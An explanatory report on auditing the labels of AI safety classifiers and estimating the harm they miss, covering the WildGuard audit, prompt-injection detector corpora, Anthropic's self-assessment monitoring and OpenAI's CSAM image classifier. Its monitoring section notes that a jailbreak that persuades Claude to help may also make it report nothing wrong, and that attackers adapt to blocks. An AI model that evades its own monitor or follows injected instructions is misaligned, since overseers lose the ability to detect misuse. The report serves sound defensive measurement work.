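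Concentrix (2024) reports that nine of its moderators checked all 538,922 images and videos against the federal legal definition between October and December 2023. Each item got two separate reviews. The moderators found 59 exceptions.

| Exception | Items |
|---|---:|
| Did not meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime outside the legal definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
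| Could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days. Meta had left the cartoon in its bank for at least a month after its own alert.

The exceptions make up 0.011% of the list, or about one entry in 9,100. A random sample of 400 entries would have had only a 4% chance of including one, so checking every entry was the only practical way to find them all. NCMEC values the audit, which Concentrix donated, at $300,000, or about 56 cents to review each entry twice. At that price, it would cost a developer about $2,200 to have people check all 4,000 texts in the earlier example.

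The true error rate may be higher than 0.011%. The moderators knew that every item was already on the list, and they were asked to agree or disagree with NCMEC's assessment. Rottier and colleagues' results suggest that this raises agreement. The moderators also had little time per item. Nine people completed nearly 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40% to 65% of their working time on reviewing. With 40-hour weeks, that leaves four to six seconds per review, and 60% of the items were videos. A few seconds may be enough for the clearest material, but hardly for judging whether someone is 17 or 18. Mixing in some items known to be outside the definition would have shown how often the moderators noticed a wrong entry.

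The audit also counted each entry once, however often it matched. A wrong entry for a popular picture could cause thousands of false reports, while one for a picture that nobody shares does no damage. Weighting the error rate by matches would require match counts for each of the 59 entries, which would have to come from the companies that scan with the list.

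## A human audit of sampled labels in WildGuard

Concentrix could check every entry on NCMEC's list, but developers who audit training labels usually have people read a sample and use it to estimate the error rate of the rest. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) give an early public example in *WildGuard*. They built an open classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply is a refusal. GPT-4 labelled much of the training data, and people relabelled 500 items.

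### How the team made and checked the labels

The training set has 86,759 items, about 87% of them synthetic. Models wrote harmful and harmless requests covering 13 kinds of harm, and many of these were disguised with jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. The team then sent prompts to eight models, adding an instruction to either comply or refuse.

Models don't always follow such instructions, so the team had GPT-4 answer the three questions for each item. If GPT-4's answer differed from the intended label, the team moved the item to the category GPT-4 chose.

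Three crowd workers judged each of the 500 items. They had passed a screening test that required at least 80% agreement with the researchers, and they did not see GPT-4's labels. The workers' majority answer matched GPT-4's on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. The project spent $4,305 on annotators in total, including for the human-labelled test set.

The audit did not cover the 17% of the training set that the paper describes as needing no check. Most of that portion came from existing datasets written by annotators, but it also includes 1,888 prompts from real conversations that OpenAI's moderation service labelled. That service scored an F1 of only 0.25 on ToxicChat in the paper's tests, so these labels needed an audit at least as much as GPT-4's did.

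Other developers have since relied on WildGuard's data and classifier. Aegis 2.0 chose its jury of models by how closely they matched the WildGuard classifier, and LEG was tested on WildGuard data. QCRI's *WildGuard* page describes a test of chatbots that uses the dataset's harmful prompts, and Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* page documents the classifier as part of a software library. Errors in the original labels can therefore affect systems whose developers never saw the audit.

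### From disagreement to an interval

If auditors disagree with a share d of n randomly chosen labels, an approximate 95% interval for the disagreement rate in the whole dataset is

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

For response harm, d is 0.18 and n is 500, which gives an interval of 14.6% to 21.4%. The intervals are 5.6% to 10.4% for prompt harm and 3.1% to 6.9% for refusal. The size of the dataset hardly matters, since a sample of 500 items gives about the same precision for ten million labels as for 50,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

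The approximation is unreliable when the sample is small or errors are few. For two errors in eight items, it gives an interval of −5% to 55%. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives the range of true error rates compatible with the result. For the same sample, its lower limit is 3%, the rate at which two or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 65%, the rate at which two or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

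Even if an audit finds no errors, the full dataset may contain some. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, the chance that n randomly sampled labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, so with no errors in 300 items, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

These intervals require a random sample, and software that looks for likely errors can't replace one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the two approaches on a collection of scanned documents. Confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, whereas human reviewers found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. Many of the errors followed a pattern, so the model had learned them. Sampling the items on which a model is least confident doesn't work well either, because a model can be more confident on the posts that people dispute, such as satire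 and reclaimed slurs (*Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, 2026).

The 82% agreement is also weaker evidence of accurate labelling than it seems. Only 17% of the replies in WildGuard's test set are harmful. If the audited sample had the same mix, a labeller that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. The training data probably contains a larger share of harmful replies, so GPT-4 did better than this comparison suggests, but the paper does not report how many disagreements were missed harm and how many were false alarms.

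*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports both rates for a similar task. Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles, flagging 65% of those that people had called toxic and 19% of the others. These figures imply that it agreed with people on about 80% of comments, but that people had called only about 22% of the comments it flagged toxic. Cohen's kappa was 0.25.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

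When an auditor disagrees with a label, the auditor may be the one who is wrong. Let π be the share of wrong labels and h the auditors' error rate. If the two kinds of error are independent and each question has two possible answers, auditor and label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

d = π(1 − h) + (1 − π)h, so π = (d − h)/(1 − 2h).

With d = 0.18 and h = 0.08, the estimated share of wrong labels is 12%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general version, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If auditors reject a share c of the wrong labels and a share f of the right ones, then

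π = (d − f)/(c − f).

A developer can measure c and f on a small set with trusted answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model that judged whether two review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (c) and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar (f). If it then called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected estimate of the share that are similar would be 8.1%. The paper sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate is below f.

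WildGuard does not report its annotators' error rate, but it can be estimated from how often they agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa (κ) on the test set was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. If a share p of items is positive, two annotators disagree on a share (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) of the items. Two annotators who err independently at rate e disagree on a share 2e(1 − e), so setting the two expressions equal gives e. A majority of three is then wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³.

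| | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disagreement with GPT-4 | 8% | 18% | 5% |
| Error rate of one annotator | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Error rate of a majority of three | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Estimated share of wrong GPT-4 labels | 3.8% | 17% | 3.8% |

The last three rows are rough estimates because they apply agreement on the test set to the audit of the training data. They also assume that annotators make mistakes independently, although people tend to misjudge the same difficult texts. If all three annotators always made the same mistakes, their majority vote would be no more accurate than one annotator's label, and the estimate for response harm would fall from 17% to 12%.

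For prompt harm, the same assumption would give a negative number of wrong labels, so either the majority was much more accurate than a single annotator, or the annotators made some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

The correction also widens the interval, because it divides by 1 − 2h. With h fixed at 0.08, the interval for response harm becomes 8% to 16%, and uncertainty about h would widen it further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak. If auditors were wrong 40% of the time, the corrected interval would be five times as wide as the original.

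### Mistakes that auditors share with the labeller

If an auditor and a labeller make the same mistake, the audit records an agreement. Let s be the share of items on which both are wrong. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

π = d − h + 2s.

The audit can't measure s, which could be anything from zero to h. With d = 0.18 and h = 0.08, the true share of wrong labels could therefore be between 10% and 26%. The independence formula gives 12%, near the bottom of that range, and shared mistakes would raise the true share.

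Suppose 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the auditors misjudge 80 items. If the errors are independent, the auditors disagree with about 206 labels and the formula correctly gives 15%. If all 80 misjudged items are among the 150 wrong labels, they disagree with only 70 labels and the formula gives −1%, which an analyst would report as zero.

Similarly, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a correction based on an error rate measured on easy items is inaccurate if the real data contains more items that are hard to judge.

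Showing auditors the model's label encourages them to repeat its mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" to quotes from community discussions about Covid-19, with five people per quote. When they worked unaided, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The suggestions did not save time.

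Those themes are open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have helped people notice something they had missed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. The researchers planted errors in emissions figures from company reports, told 2,784 people that the figures were the work of an AI system, and asked them whether each figure was correct. People caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors they could find only by applying the written rules.

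Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than trust in AI. Either way, this kind of review tends to miss the errors most likely to recur. If a dataset had 50 slips and 50 misreadings of the rule, reviewers with these catch rates would miss 9 slips and about 35 misreadings.

Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. On WildGuard's form, annotators were asked for an explanation only if they answered "unsure", which may have discouraged them from choosing that answer. Asking for a short reason with every answer would remove the incentive to avoid "unsure".

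Outside experiments, it is hard to tell how much of people's agreement with a model is misplaced trust. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated advertisements accepted 75% of the product faults that a model pointed out. On other advertisements, only 46% of the model's findings matched the labels of people who had not seen them. It is unclear how much of the gap is over-trust, because the advertisements the reviewers saw had no independent labels.

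The simplest way to keep a model's answer from influencing annotators is to hide it. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) hid the prompts, harm categories and automatic labels from 50 people who judged 790 video segments. Fleiss' kappa was 0.864 for whether to withhold a segment, so independent auditors can agree closely when the task is clear. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's labels only after annotators had recorded their own, which still lets a team learn from the model's labels. If a team has to show suggestions to work quickly, it can follow *GAZE* (2025) and send a fixed share of the accepted items to reviewers who haven't seen the suggestions.

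### How many items each category needs

A low overall error rate can hide a category in which most labels are wrong. If a category makes up 4% of a dataset and 60% of its labels are wrong, while 5% are wrong everywhere else, the overall rate is only 7.2%. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) describes an automatic check of 10,985 synthetic text-message scams. The check changed 439 labels, about 4% of the total, and 195 of the changes were in conversations about Medicare, the US health insurance programme.

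If WildGuard's 500 audited items were spread evenly over its 13 kinds of harm, each category would have about 38. At an 18% disagreement rate, the margin of error for each category would be plus or minus 12 percentage points. Real datasets are less evenly spread. In GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues' benchmark, only 70 of the 10,647 unsafe texts with a single category concern child abuse. The table shows what a random sample of 500 of these texts would contain, and how high a category's error rate could still be if the auditors found no errors in it.

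| Category | Texts in GuardZoo | Expected in a sample of 500 | Error rate still possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech, discrimination and harassment | 2,259 | 106 | 3% |
| Cyberattack | 640 | 30 | 10% |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 154 | 7 | 35% |
| Child abuse | 70 | 3 | 63% |

A developer should therefore decide how many items to draw from each category separately. To estimate a rate near p with a margin of m, the number needed is

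n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

Estimating an error rate of around 10% with a margin of 5 points takes 138 items per category, or about 1,800 for 13 categories. A developer who only wants to find badly labelled categories needs fewer. If 10% of a category's labels are wrong, a random sample of 29 items has a 95% chance of including at least one error. People can read all 70 texts in a category as small as child abuse in GuardZoo.

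*AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of AI agents' actions during attacks, sampled 200 examples from each of its six categories and found 99.6% of the 1,200 correctly labelled, which leaves about five errors. If these were spread evenly, each category's error rate would be about 0.4%, but if all five were in one category, its error rate would be 2.5%. Publishing the number of errors in each category would show how they were distributed. When categories differ in size, the overall error rate is the average of the category rates weighted by each category's share of the dataset, because a plain average would give small categories too much weight.

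### Separating wrong labels from unclear rules

An auditor and a labeller can also disagree because the rule doesn't settle the case, or because they applied different rules. WildGuard's annotators had a written definition of harm that listed explicit sexual content, misinformation, privacy violations and other kinds of harm, plus anything harmful "by common sense". The GPT-4 prompt printed in the paper has no such list. Its question is whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies".

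If the team used that prompt for the training labels too, different instructions probably caused some of the disagreements. GPT-4 could reasonably label a request for explicit fiction harmless when the annotators' definition counted it as harmful. GPT-4 also did not have to judge whether refusals were harmful, while the annotators judged every reply. A reply that refused half of a request but gave harmful help with the other half could easily get different labels.

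An adjudicator should decide the disputed items by looking at both answers without knowing which came from the model, and should name the sentence of the rule that decides each case. To test whether the rule is clear, two new readers can do this separately. If they choose the same sentence and reach the same answer, the rule is clear enough to decide the case, and either the label or the auditor was wrong. If they rely on different sentences, or can't find one, the rule needs editing.

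Adjudicators should also read some of the items on which the auditor and the label agreed, because both can be wrong. Suppose an audit of 500 items has 90 disagreements. The adjudicators find that the label was wrong in 50, the auditor was wrong in 25 and the rule was unclear in 15. They then read 100 of the 410 agreements and find 4 wrong labels, which suggests about 16 in all 410. The estimated label error rate is 66 out of 500, or 13%, and the rule was unclear for another 3%. Reading only the disagreements would have given an error rate of 10%.

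Labelling slips and unclear rules need different remedies. Relabelling fixes a slip, but when the rule is unclear, a second labeller will often repeat the first one's choice. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) traces many inaccurate labels to vague instructions. In an early draft of *AgentDrift*, fewer than one in ten of the examples labelled as attacked were correct because the labels were loosely described, and the team rewrote the labelling rules before accepting any data.

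Discarding disputed items makes an audit's results look better than they were. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) leaves items that most annotators marked "uncertain" out of its agreement calculation, and Rao and colleagues removed test items on which no two annotators agreed. Both choices are reasonable if researchers report how many items they removed, since a classifier will still have to label similar texts in use.

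### Eight records from a prompt-injection corpus

Some published checks are too small to estimate a rate. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, a revision of an April 2026 preprint, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited the evaluation of their own detector. The detector looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The labels on its 5,000 test records came from earlier collections or templates, and nobody had annotated the records independently.

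The detector flagged 178 of the 1,521 records labelled benign, including 143 that a simpler version had passed. The researchers read eight randomly chosen records from the 143. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was a request for software to take over a vehicle's controls, which had been wrongly labelled benign. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which may break a content rule but doesn't fit the corpus's labels.

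Two anomalies in eight give the exact interval of 3% to 65% calculated earlier, or roughly 5 to 93 of the 143 records. Counting only the one clearly wrong label gives 0.3% to 53%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş state that their result does not estimate a rate.

A larger sample of this kind would still overstate the corpus's error rate, because it includes only records where the detector disagreed with the label. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records labelled benign are really attacks. A detector that flags 90% of attacks and 10% of benign texts would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 truly benign records. About 16% of the flagged records would be mislabelled, compared with 2% of all the records. Reading apparent false alarms is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't show how common they are, and it misses every attack that the detector also classifies as benign.

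Copies also make the rate harder to measure. Most of the 5,000 records are existing texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, so the corpus contains at most 1,286 independent texts. When the researchers allowed for this, the interval around the detector's false-positive rate widened from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%. A label audit needs the same adjustment because each copy takes its label from its source.

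*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, reports a sounder check. Its first author drew 300 of 8,663 records from separate groups and labelled them without seeing the model's labels or where each record came from. The model's labels matched the author's with an F1 of 0.97 for broad classes of attack and 0.92 for specific techniques. Because there was only one auditor, who presumably knew the classification well, the check can't show whether other people would read the definitions the same way.

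### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in a test set limit the score that even a perfect classifier can reach. WildGuard's test set has 299 harmful replies and 1,467 harmless ones. If 3% of those labels flipped at random, 9 harmful replies would be labelled harmless and 44 harmless ones would be labelled harmful. A classifier that judged every reply correctly would then score 97% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.92.

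On this test, the WildGuard classifier had an F1 of 0.754 for response harm, compared with 0.768 for its closest open competitor and 0.773 for GPT-4. The annotators' kappa was 0.50, so these differences of less than two points are too small to rank the three models with confidence.

Shared mistakes can also change the ranking. After the annotators had voted, Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items on which it disagreed with them. This can correct annotators' mistakes that GPT-4 did not make. But each question has only two possible answers, so if the inspection was careful, GPT-4 also chose every wrong label that remains. A better classifier that answered those items correctly would be marked wrong, while GPT-4, and perhaps a classifier trained on its labels, would be marked right. Rao and colleagues could have estimated the number of such labels by also inspecting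 a random sample of the items on which GPT-4 and the annotators agreed.

A flawed labelling rule can do more damage than scattered errors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) first labelled an agent's data as attacked if it contained the exact text of the attack. The software had changed the line breaks in longer attacks, so every example of one attack type was labelled benign, and a detector that caught them all would have seemed to raise false alarms. The fix was to run the same tool call with and without the attack and compare the outputs.

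*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found similar faults in public benchmarks. Its refusal detector appeared to raise four false alarms on the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, but three were explicit refusals that the benchmark had labelled "no refusal". In another benchmark, correcting the labels raised the number of replies counted as following an injected instruction from 211 to 293 out of 300. That left only seven replies for measuring false alarms, far too few for a useful estimate.

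A classifier can do fairly well despite imperfect training labels, but measuring how well requires reliable test labels. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect cyberbullying and tested them on human-labelled messages. Accuracy was 81.5% after training on human labels and 79.1% after training on a model's labels. If the model had also labelled the test messages, the second classifier could have scored higher by repeating the model's mistakes, which might have hidden the difference. A developer who can have people check only a few thousand labels should therefore start with the test set.

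## Estimates of missed harm in deployed classifiers

Once a classifier is deployed, its developer mostly sees the items it flags. Reviewers decide which of these items break the rule, and their decisions are used to measure the classifier's precision. They never see the harmful items it missed, so their reviews cannot measure its recall.

Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged conversations and find 120 harmful, so precision is about 60% and about 1,200 of the flagged conversations are harmful. They also read 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find one harmful. Scaling up gives 998 missed cases and a recall of 55%. But the exact 95% interval for one case in 1,000 runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the classifier could have missed anywhere from about 25 to 5,500 cases, and recall could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

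The interval is wide because harm is rare in the unflagged traffic. WildGuard's auditors could learn a lot from 500 labels because up to 18% of them were disputed. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 61,000 of these conversations to estimate the number of missed cases to within 25%.

Some companies don't read any of the material their classifiers leave unflagged. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company's experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Anthropic, gives two reasons for not reading unflagged conversations. Reading them raises privacy concerns, and there are far too many of them. Medical statisticians call the error that results from checking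 only flagged cases verification bias, because doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose screening test was positive.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

A company can also have a second model read everything and count what the first one missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

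The method adds little computation because the system still holds the results of processing the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site, reports an increase of less than 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions. The classifier's verdicts are also weak labels, so the 78% measures agreement with another model and could differ a lot from true recall.

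Suppose the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. Between 580 and 780 of these are truly harmful. Self-assessment may also have caught any number of the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

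Anthropic's training method suggests a figure nearer the bottom of such a range. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that teacher's. A model trained this way tends to miss what its teacher misses. If the stronger classifier used the teacher or a closely related model, self-assessment would probably miss much of what that classifier missed. In the example, if self-assessment missed all 200 of those conversations and caught 78% of the other 800, its recall would be 62%.

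A false-positive rate of 1% also produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 10,000 others. Some of those 10,000 could be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, but people would have to read them to find out. Anthropic reduces the review load by grouping each day's flags by organisation and sending accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. This should raise precision, but it makes the system less likely to catch someone who misuses Claude only once.

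Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to NCMEC. In September, the method exposed a group using Anthropic's coding agent to automate scams in which fraudsters win victims' trust before taking their money.

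Finds like these prove that the other methods' recall was lower than it had seemed, but they don't show how much harm all the methods missed. The child-abuse case also shows how much recall depends on whether accounts or violations are counted. Suppose a classifier catches 1,000 abusive accounts with one violation each and misses one account with 100,000 violations. Its recall is 99.9% by account but about 1% by violation, so a company that wants to stop repeat abuse needs both figures.

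Zhang and colleagues report that the discoveries also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Missed cases make good training examples because they come from areas where a classifier is known to fail. But if a developer also builds a test set from them, it will measure recall only on harm that self-assessment can detect.

Anthropic tested whether the method works on harm it was not trained to find by removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. 凤凰网 reports that recall on the missing category barely fell, staying above 80% for fraud. That is encouraging, but the underlying model had presumably already been trained on a lot of text about fraud, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misuse that nobody has described yet.

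O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it to report nothing wrong. A separate classifier, even a less capable one, does not share the state the attacker has manipulated. When researchers tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, since a blocked attacker learns which wording failed and tries another. Recall measured on people who don't know they are being monitored therefore poorly predicts recall on those who do.

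Sumers and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic monitoring system in which a model summarised each conversation, then summarised those summaries into a report on each user. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. Reviewers read each report first and opened the conversations only if they agreed that the report pointed to a violation, so if a summary had left out the harm, they would have counted a miss as a correct pass. In a separate check against original conversations from internal red-teaming and real use, people judged 98% of the summaries complete enough. That is an average over the whole sample, so the rate could differ for rare kinds of harm.

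### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that is free to approved organisations (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the classifier's definitions, its training data, and its results on test sets and in live use. ROOST, which makes free moderation software and was OpenAI's partner for the launch, says this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

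The classifier's measured precision and recall both depend on how the harmful content is defined. The company SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These detections are correct under a rule that covers drawings, but some could count as false positives under the legal definition that Concentrix's moderators applied to NCMEC's list, which excludes some drawings.

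The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in live use. If a classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share π of images is abusive, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With a recall of 85%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one abusive image in 10,000 uploads, precision is 7.8%, far below what a balanced test set would show. A developer can use the same calculation to reweight test results to the expected base rate, provided that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on live images as in the test.

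For the live evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. The article adds that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52).

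The improvement matters to the people who review these images, because they would see about half as many, but recall can't be calculated from it. Suppose the old tool flags 10,000 images, the new one flags 5,200, and each finds 2,000 abusive images. Both tools would have a recall of 91% if the uploads contained 2,200 abusive images and 25% if they contained 8,000, but the comparison between them would be the same in either case.

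The overlap between the two tools' findings would narrow this down a little. If 1,600 of each tool's 2,000 images are the same, the tools have found 2,400 different abusive images between them, so neither has a recall above 83%. Ecologists estimate a whole animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method would give 2,000 × 2,000 / 1,600 = 2,500 abusive images here and a recall of 80%. But it assumes that the two tools miss images independently. Images that are hard for one classifier are usually hard for another, so the true total would probably be higher and recall lower.

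Early users reported results with different denominators. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Precision across all flags should be lower. At invideo AI, a video-making service, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, which could understate precision if some confirmed cases led to a different penalty. Neither figure includes content the classifier passed.

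Estimating recall requires images already known to be abusive, and NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, examined the published results. The classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the first group and 10% to 16% of the others, so an abusive image of a Black child was two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected.

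A single recall figure would hide this difference and would also change with the mix of images. If recall is 61% for a tenth of the abusive images and 87% for the rest, overall recall is 84%. If the lower-recall group makes up 30% of abusive images on another platform, the same classifier's overall recall there is 79%.

Rodriguez and colleagues say their warning holds only if the test set resembles real abuse images. The race tags may also contain errors, and they note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. Camille François, one of the researchers, works at ROOST, so the praise does not come entirely from outsiders. Other makers of these classifiers have published no comparable figures, so nobody knows whether their classifiers do better.

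According to ROOST, the card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and notes that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. Official totals from NCMEC and other hotlines cannot fill these gaps because they depend on how much companies detect and report, so they can rise when detection improves even if abuse has not increased.

### Sampling by score band

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. If the scores are informative, missed harm will be much more common just below the threshold than at the bottom of the range. Reviewers can therefore divide the unflagged items into score bands and sample some bands more heavily than others.

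To get the smallest margin of error from n reviews, they should give band b

n_b = n × N_b√(p_b(1 − p_b)) / Σ N_j√(p_j(1 − p_j)),

where N_b is the number of items in the band, p_b is the share that is harmful, and the sum runs over all bands. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. It gives more reviews to large bands and to bands where the answers vary. The table applies it to 10,000 reviews of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, with invented rates of harm.

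| Score band | Conversations | Harmful | Reviews in a plain random sample | Reviews under Neyman's rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 480 (6%) | 80 | 936 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 360 (0.4%) | 902 | 2,797 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 180 (0.02%) | 9,018 | 6,267 |

With a plain random sample, the margin of error on the 1,020 missed cases is about ±625. Neyman's rule reduces it to about ±400. A plain random sample would need nearly 25,000 reviews to reach the same margin.

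The results then have to be weighted back to the size of each band, as Cisco did with its WildChat sample. Suppose reviewers find 56, 11 and 1 harmful conversations in the three bands. The estimated number missed is

8,000 × 56/936 + 90,000 × 11/2,797 + 900,000 × 1/6,267 ≈ 976.

An analyst who forgot the weights would apply the rate of 68 harmful conversations in 10,000 to all the unflagged traffic and report 6,786 harmful conversations.

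The estimate is still least reliable in the lowest band, where each harmful conversation found adds 144 to the total, so finding one more or one fewer changes it noticeably. With a budget of 1,000 reviews instead of 10,000, the band would get about 627. Reviewers would probably find no harmful conversations among those, and the band could still contain more than 4,000 missed cases.

The rule also needs the harm rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Developers can estimate them from a small trial, but if the trial finds no harm in the lowest band, the formula gives that band no reviews. It is safer to assume a small positive rate or to set a minimum number of reviews for each band. Otherwise the audit will miss harmful content that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, such as a scam written in a language that was rare in its training data.

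A second model can help search that band. Suppose it flags 9,000 of the band's 900,000 conversations, and 90 of those 9,000 are truly harmful. Reading 900 of the flagged conversations would turn up about nine harmful ones, whereas 900 random conversations from the whole band would contain 0.18 on average. Anthropic could use its self-assessment this way for its other classifiers. The conversations that neither model flags still need their own sample, because both models missed any harm in them.

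### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Reviewers may have no access to live traffic but know a classifier's error rates from a test set. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrected an audit's disagreement rate in the previous section, can then estimate how much harm there is in total. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier passes. If it flags a share p of all items, the share that is truly harmful is

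θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so a model that got everything wrong would still score 30%. The paper also gives a confidence interval and code for calculating it.

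The correction works less well when harm is rare. Suppose the classifier in the example at the start of this section missed 1,000 harmful conversations. Its sensitivity is then 1,200/2,200, or 54.5%, and its specificity is 99.92%. With a flag rate of 0.2%, the formula correctly gives 2,200 harmful conversations per million. If the developer had measured specificity as 99.90%, the estimate would be about 1,840. At 99.80% it would be zero, and below that it would be negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 77,000 harmless examples with reliable labels.

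The formula also takes recall as an input, so a developer can't use it to detect a fall in recall. If the classifier caught 90% of harmful items in a test set full of familiar attacks, a developer who used that figure would estimate 1,333 harmful conversations, with 133 of them missed, when the classifier had actually missed 1,000.

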